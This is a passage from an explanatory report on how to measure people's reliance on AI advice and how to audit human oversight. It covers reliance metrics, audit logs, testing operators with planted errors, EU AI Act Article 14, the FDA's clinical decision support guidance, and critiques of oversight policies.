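| Accepts everything | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows an independent source | 93.6% | 90% | 98% |

A single score that combines how often people accept right advice and how often they override wrong advice can hide a failure in one of the two. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised a combined score by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice in 37.7% of cases with explanations and 40.0% without them, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The gain came from accepting more right advice, and the experiment did not show that explanations helped participants catch errors.

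### Comparing answers before and after the advice

A person who accepts right advice may have known the answer already. To find out what the advice changed, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer a question, receive the advice and then answer again. They count only the cases in which the first answer differs from the advice, because when the two agree nobody can tell which one the person relied on. This gives two measures:

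- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases in which the person was first wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases in which she was first right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her answer.

In the Spanish experiment with criminal cases, 49 people judged the third case correctly before they saw the AI's wrong rating. At most 32 of them were still right afterwards, so their relative self-reliance was no higher than 65%.

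A low figure does not always mean poor judgement. In the earlier example, a doctor who cannot tell a more accurate system's good advice from its bad advice does best to follow it every time. Her relative AI reliance is 100% and her relative self-reliance is zero, yet she gets 90 of 100 cases right, instead of the 80 she would get right alone. A colleague who accepts 14 of the system's 18 corrections, and keeps six of his eight right answers that the system disputes, gets 92 right. For this reason, *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a person's results with what the person or the AI would achieve alone, and with the best possible combination of the two.

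Neither measure counts cases in which the doctor and the system are both wrong. These errors still harm patients, and they will be common if the doctor and the system rely on the same faulty record, so an audit has to count them separately.

Few published figures can serve as a standard for professional staff. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 20 of which tested novices, and found no agreement on which measures to use. The experiments on deciding first found that asking people for an answer before they see the recommendation changes how they work. Results from an audit that collects these first answers may therefore not reflect how staff work when nobody asks for them.

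### What to log

An auditor can calculate these measures only if the organisation keeps the right records.

| What to record | What an auditor can find out |
|---|---|
| The recommendation exactly as the operator saw it | Whether it was wrong, even if someone has since corrected the system |
| The sources she consulted, and the date of the observation in each | Whether the sources were independent and current |
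| The value she read on the decisive point | Whether she took in what she opened |
| Her decision on each part of the recommendation | Whether she accepted one part and overrode another |
| The fact on which she based the decision | Whether she knew something the system lacked |
| The later outcome, and how anyone learned it | Whether the decision was right |

Researchers could study the faulty risk scores in Allegheny County because they knew which score staff had seen in each case. If the county had kept only the corrected scores, researchers could not have traced how staff responded to the wrong ones.

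The log also needs an entry for "could not verify". Tan (2026), in *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering*, describes the structural analysis of an aircraft wing part in which some calculated stresses looked favourable, but there was too little evidence that the calculation was accurate enough. The procedure did not count those results as a pass and sent them to an engineer for judgement. Tan also points out that a record of human acceptance does not establish that the accepted work is correct. Writing "approved by supervisor" in the "outcome" column therefore records a second opinion rather than the outcome.

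Staff may stop overriding the system if they expect managers to use the log against them. When someone misses an error, the EDPS paper recommends that organisations look for causes in the alerts, the interface and the procedures before they blame that person.

### Testing with planted errors

If one recommendation in 1,000 is wrong, an operator has to handle about 60,000 recommendations to encounter 60 errors. An organisation can get results sooner by inserting wrong recommendations itself and counting how many the operators accept. X-ray screening already uses a version of this called Threat Image Projection. According to the EDPS paper, the software inserts images of fictional threats at unpredictable intervals and immediately shows the operator whether she caught each one.

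If operators' true miss rate is *m*, the chance that they catch all *n* planted errors is (1 − *m*)^*n*. When they do catch them all, the 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of *m* at which that chance falls to 5%, which is about 3/*n*. An organisation therefore needs about 60 planted errors, all caught, to claim a miss rate of at most 5%, and about 300 to claim at most 1%.

If operators accept one of the 60, the upper limit rises to about 7.7%. To support the 5% claim with one miss allowed, the organisation needs 93 planted errors. It has to choose the number beforehand, because someone who keeps adding tests until the result looks good will eventually succeed by luck.

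The rule holds only if the tests are independent and conditions stay the same. If 20 operators each catch three planted errors, the 60 catches support a claim about the group, but any one operator could still miss as many as 63% of errors. Testing staff with 60 misspelt drug names also doesn't measure whether they notice a stale record. An operator who rejects everything would pass the test, so the organisation must also report how much correct advice that operator accepted in the same weeks.

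Operators will probably check more carefully when they know they are being tested. A surprise test therefore gives a better measure of their usual performance than an announced test, which measures what they are able to do. A reasonable compromise is to tell staff that tests take place but not when.

Planting errors regularly also gives people more reason to check. The doctor in the earlier example needed more than ten hours of lookups to find one error in a very reliable system. If the hospital planted ten more errors per 1,000 recommendations, she would find one about every hour. That may keep her alert, but the miss rate the hospital measures during this period applies only while the planting continues. Staff may also learn to recognise the planted errors. If they catch nearly all of those but miss many of the real errors found later, the tests are too easy.

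Nobody outside the test should suffer from a planted error. The safest method is to use fictitious cases in a copy of the system. In live work, the software has to intercept any planted error that a reviewer accepts before it takes effect, and show the correct recommendation at once. The organisation should alter only the recommendation, not the reference data, since another doctor might rely on a falsified medication list. It should not plant errors in emergencies, when even a short delay can do harm. A military command can run the test in an exercise, for example by pairing an old target record with a newer image that contradicts it.

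### Auditing when nobody learns the right answer

When the outcome stays unknown, as it does for detained defendants, an auditor can ask reviewers to work out the right answer from evidence the operator could have obtained, without telling them what the system recommended or what the operator decided. If the reviewers often disagree, the audit's error rates are uncertain.

Reviewers have to examine accepted recommendations as well as overrides. Suppose staff accept 950 recommendations and override 50. Reviewers examine all 50 overrides and find that the recommendation was wrong in 30. They also examine a random 95 of the accepted recommendations and find two wrong. Each accepted case in the sample represents ten, so the best estimate is that 20 errors got through and staff caught 30 of 50, or 60%. Without this scaling, the result would be 30 of 32, or 94%. Because the sample contains only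 two errors, the estimate is imprecise, and the true share could be anywhere from about 30% to more than 90%.

The EDPS paper warns that reviewing a sample finds errors only after the decisions have taken effect, and can miss errors concentrated in a group with few cases in the sample. It recommends reviewing more of the high-risk and low-confidence cases. An auditor who does this must again weight each case by how many cases it represents.

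Using a second AI to supply the right answers is risky. Tan cites a study of more than 350 language models that found their errors were substantially correlated, so two models may agree because they made the same mistake.

If reviewers cannot establish the right answer, an auditor can still check whether operators used an independent source and a recent observation. If they did, that is evidence that they followed the procedure, but the audit report should not present it as evidence that they caught errors. Planted errors are especially useful in these cases because whoever plants them knows the right answer.

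### The EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems, a category that includes biometric identification, so that people can effectively oversee them (INNOQ, *Article 14*). The person overseeing a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to stop it safely (European Commission, *Article 14*).

These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the start of the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists, including biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

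Article 14 also names automation bias and requires providers to enable the people who oversee a system to remain aware that they may rely on it too much. Awareness may not prevent over-reliance, since many students in the plant experiment followed a wrong diagnosis despite a warning.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) argues that traditional compliance tests cannot easily assess human oversight duties. An inspector can test a stop button by pressing it, but needs evidence of what staff do when the system is wrong to judge whether they would press it when, and only when, they should.

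The rule for biometric identification is more specific: nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. However, it does not require them to use different reference data, so the same wrongly labelled photograph could mislead them both.

The text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya exempts law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule where the rule is considered disproportionate under EU or national law. In these fields a false match can lead to an arrest or a refusal of entry, so an agency that uses the exemption has even more reason to measure how often its officers accept false matches.

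The EDPS paper gives more practical detail than the Act, though it offers no legal interpretation. It recommends regular external audits of how far operators depend on the system, when they see its output, whether they have the time and information to intervene, and whether their employer welcomes disagreement. It also calls for standard measures of oversight, which do not yet exist.

### The FDA's guidance on clinical software

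In 2016 the US Congress exempted some decision-support software for health professionals from regulation as a medical device. One of the four conditions for exemption is that the developer intends these professionals to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) explains how it interprets this condition in its non-binding guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which it issued on 29 January to replace a version from earlier that month.

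The FDA recommends that developers state what data their software needs and of what quality, explain in plain language how it works, and describe the studies that tested it. It also recommends that they identify the software's sources, for example by giving the date or version of a clinical guideline, and that the output show when patient data are missing, corrupted or unexpected. A doctor could then see that a patient's medication list was incomplete before relying on a drug alert.

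Software for urgent decisions does not qualify, because clinicians are unlikely to have time to review the basis for its advice. Developers can still sell it if they meet the rules for medical devices. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. The guidance does include the example of a tool that predicts a heart attack or similar event within the next 24 hours, which remains a device.

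The guidance also states that automation bias increases in urgent situations. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, objects that the agency cites only one paper, from 2004, to support its concern. The objection has some merit, because experiments on time pressure have produced mixed results. But the exclusion does not depend on the claim about urgency and bias, because a doctor who has no time to look up the reference data cannot check the recommendation, however much or little she trusts the software.

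A greater weakness is that the condition concerns what information clinicians have, but the harm depends on whether they use it. The medical students who received wrong alerts seldom opened the handbook page they most needed, although they easily could have. The FDA says developers may sometimes need to test whether their product is usable enough to meet the condition. Planting errors in such a test would also show whether clinicians catch mistakes when using the product.

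### Whether oversight duties legitimise a failing check

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argued that people cannot do what such policies expect of them. In his view, the policies then give governments a reason to adopt flawed algorithms, because everyone assumes a person will catch the mistakes, and they let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm.

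Two cases in the EDPS paper fit this objection. From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories that determined how much support they got. Advisers could override it, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or forbade overrides. Australia's Robodebt scheme sent debt notices to welfare recipients when their reported income did not match tax data. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices, but they worked under targets that rewarded the number issued, and many processed notices without a proper review.

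One reply is that management failed in these cases, and that people can oversee a system under the right conditions. The EDPS paper takes four such conditions from Sterz and colleagues. Operators need the means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the freedom to override, and intentions that fit the role. Poland's advisers lacked the third, and Robodebt's targets undermined the fourth. These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because an operator who meets all four can still open the right readings without taking them in.

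Laux (2023) replies that institutions should plan for overseers to fail. His proposals, as the EDPS paper summarises them, include requiring written justification for using a system at all, rotating its overseers, giving decisions to more than one person, publishing tests of how well oversight performs, and letting affected people go to court. Laux concedes that these measures would not remove all risk from AI systems. They may also fail where the organisation's own aims are the problem. In an experiment with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, participants were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests first.

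The EDPS paper accepts much of Green's objection. It proposes that institutions review systems before deployment, for example through public evaluation and approval, and that systems that violate fundamental rights be banned even if a person checks them.

Whether people can perform the check depends on the task. The child-welfare staff partly made up for faulty scores, while most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they overrode. An agency can find out which group its staff resemble by planting errors for them to catch. If they accept 20 of 60 planted errors, the agency can no longer cite their review as the safeguard that makes the system acceptable, and it has to improve the check or stop using the system for that decision. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance sets a miss rate at which an organisation would have to make that choice.
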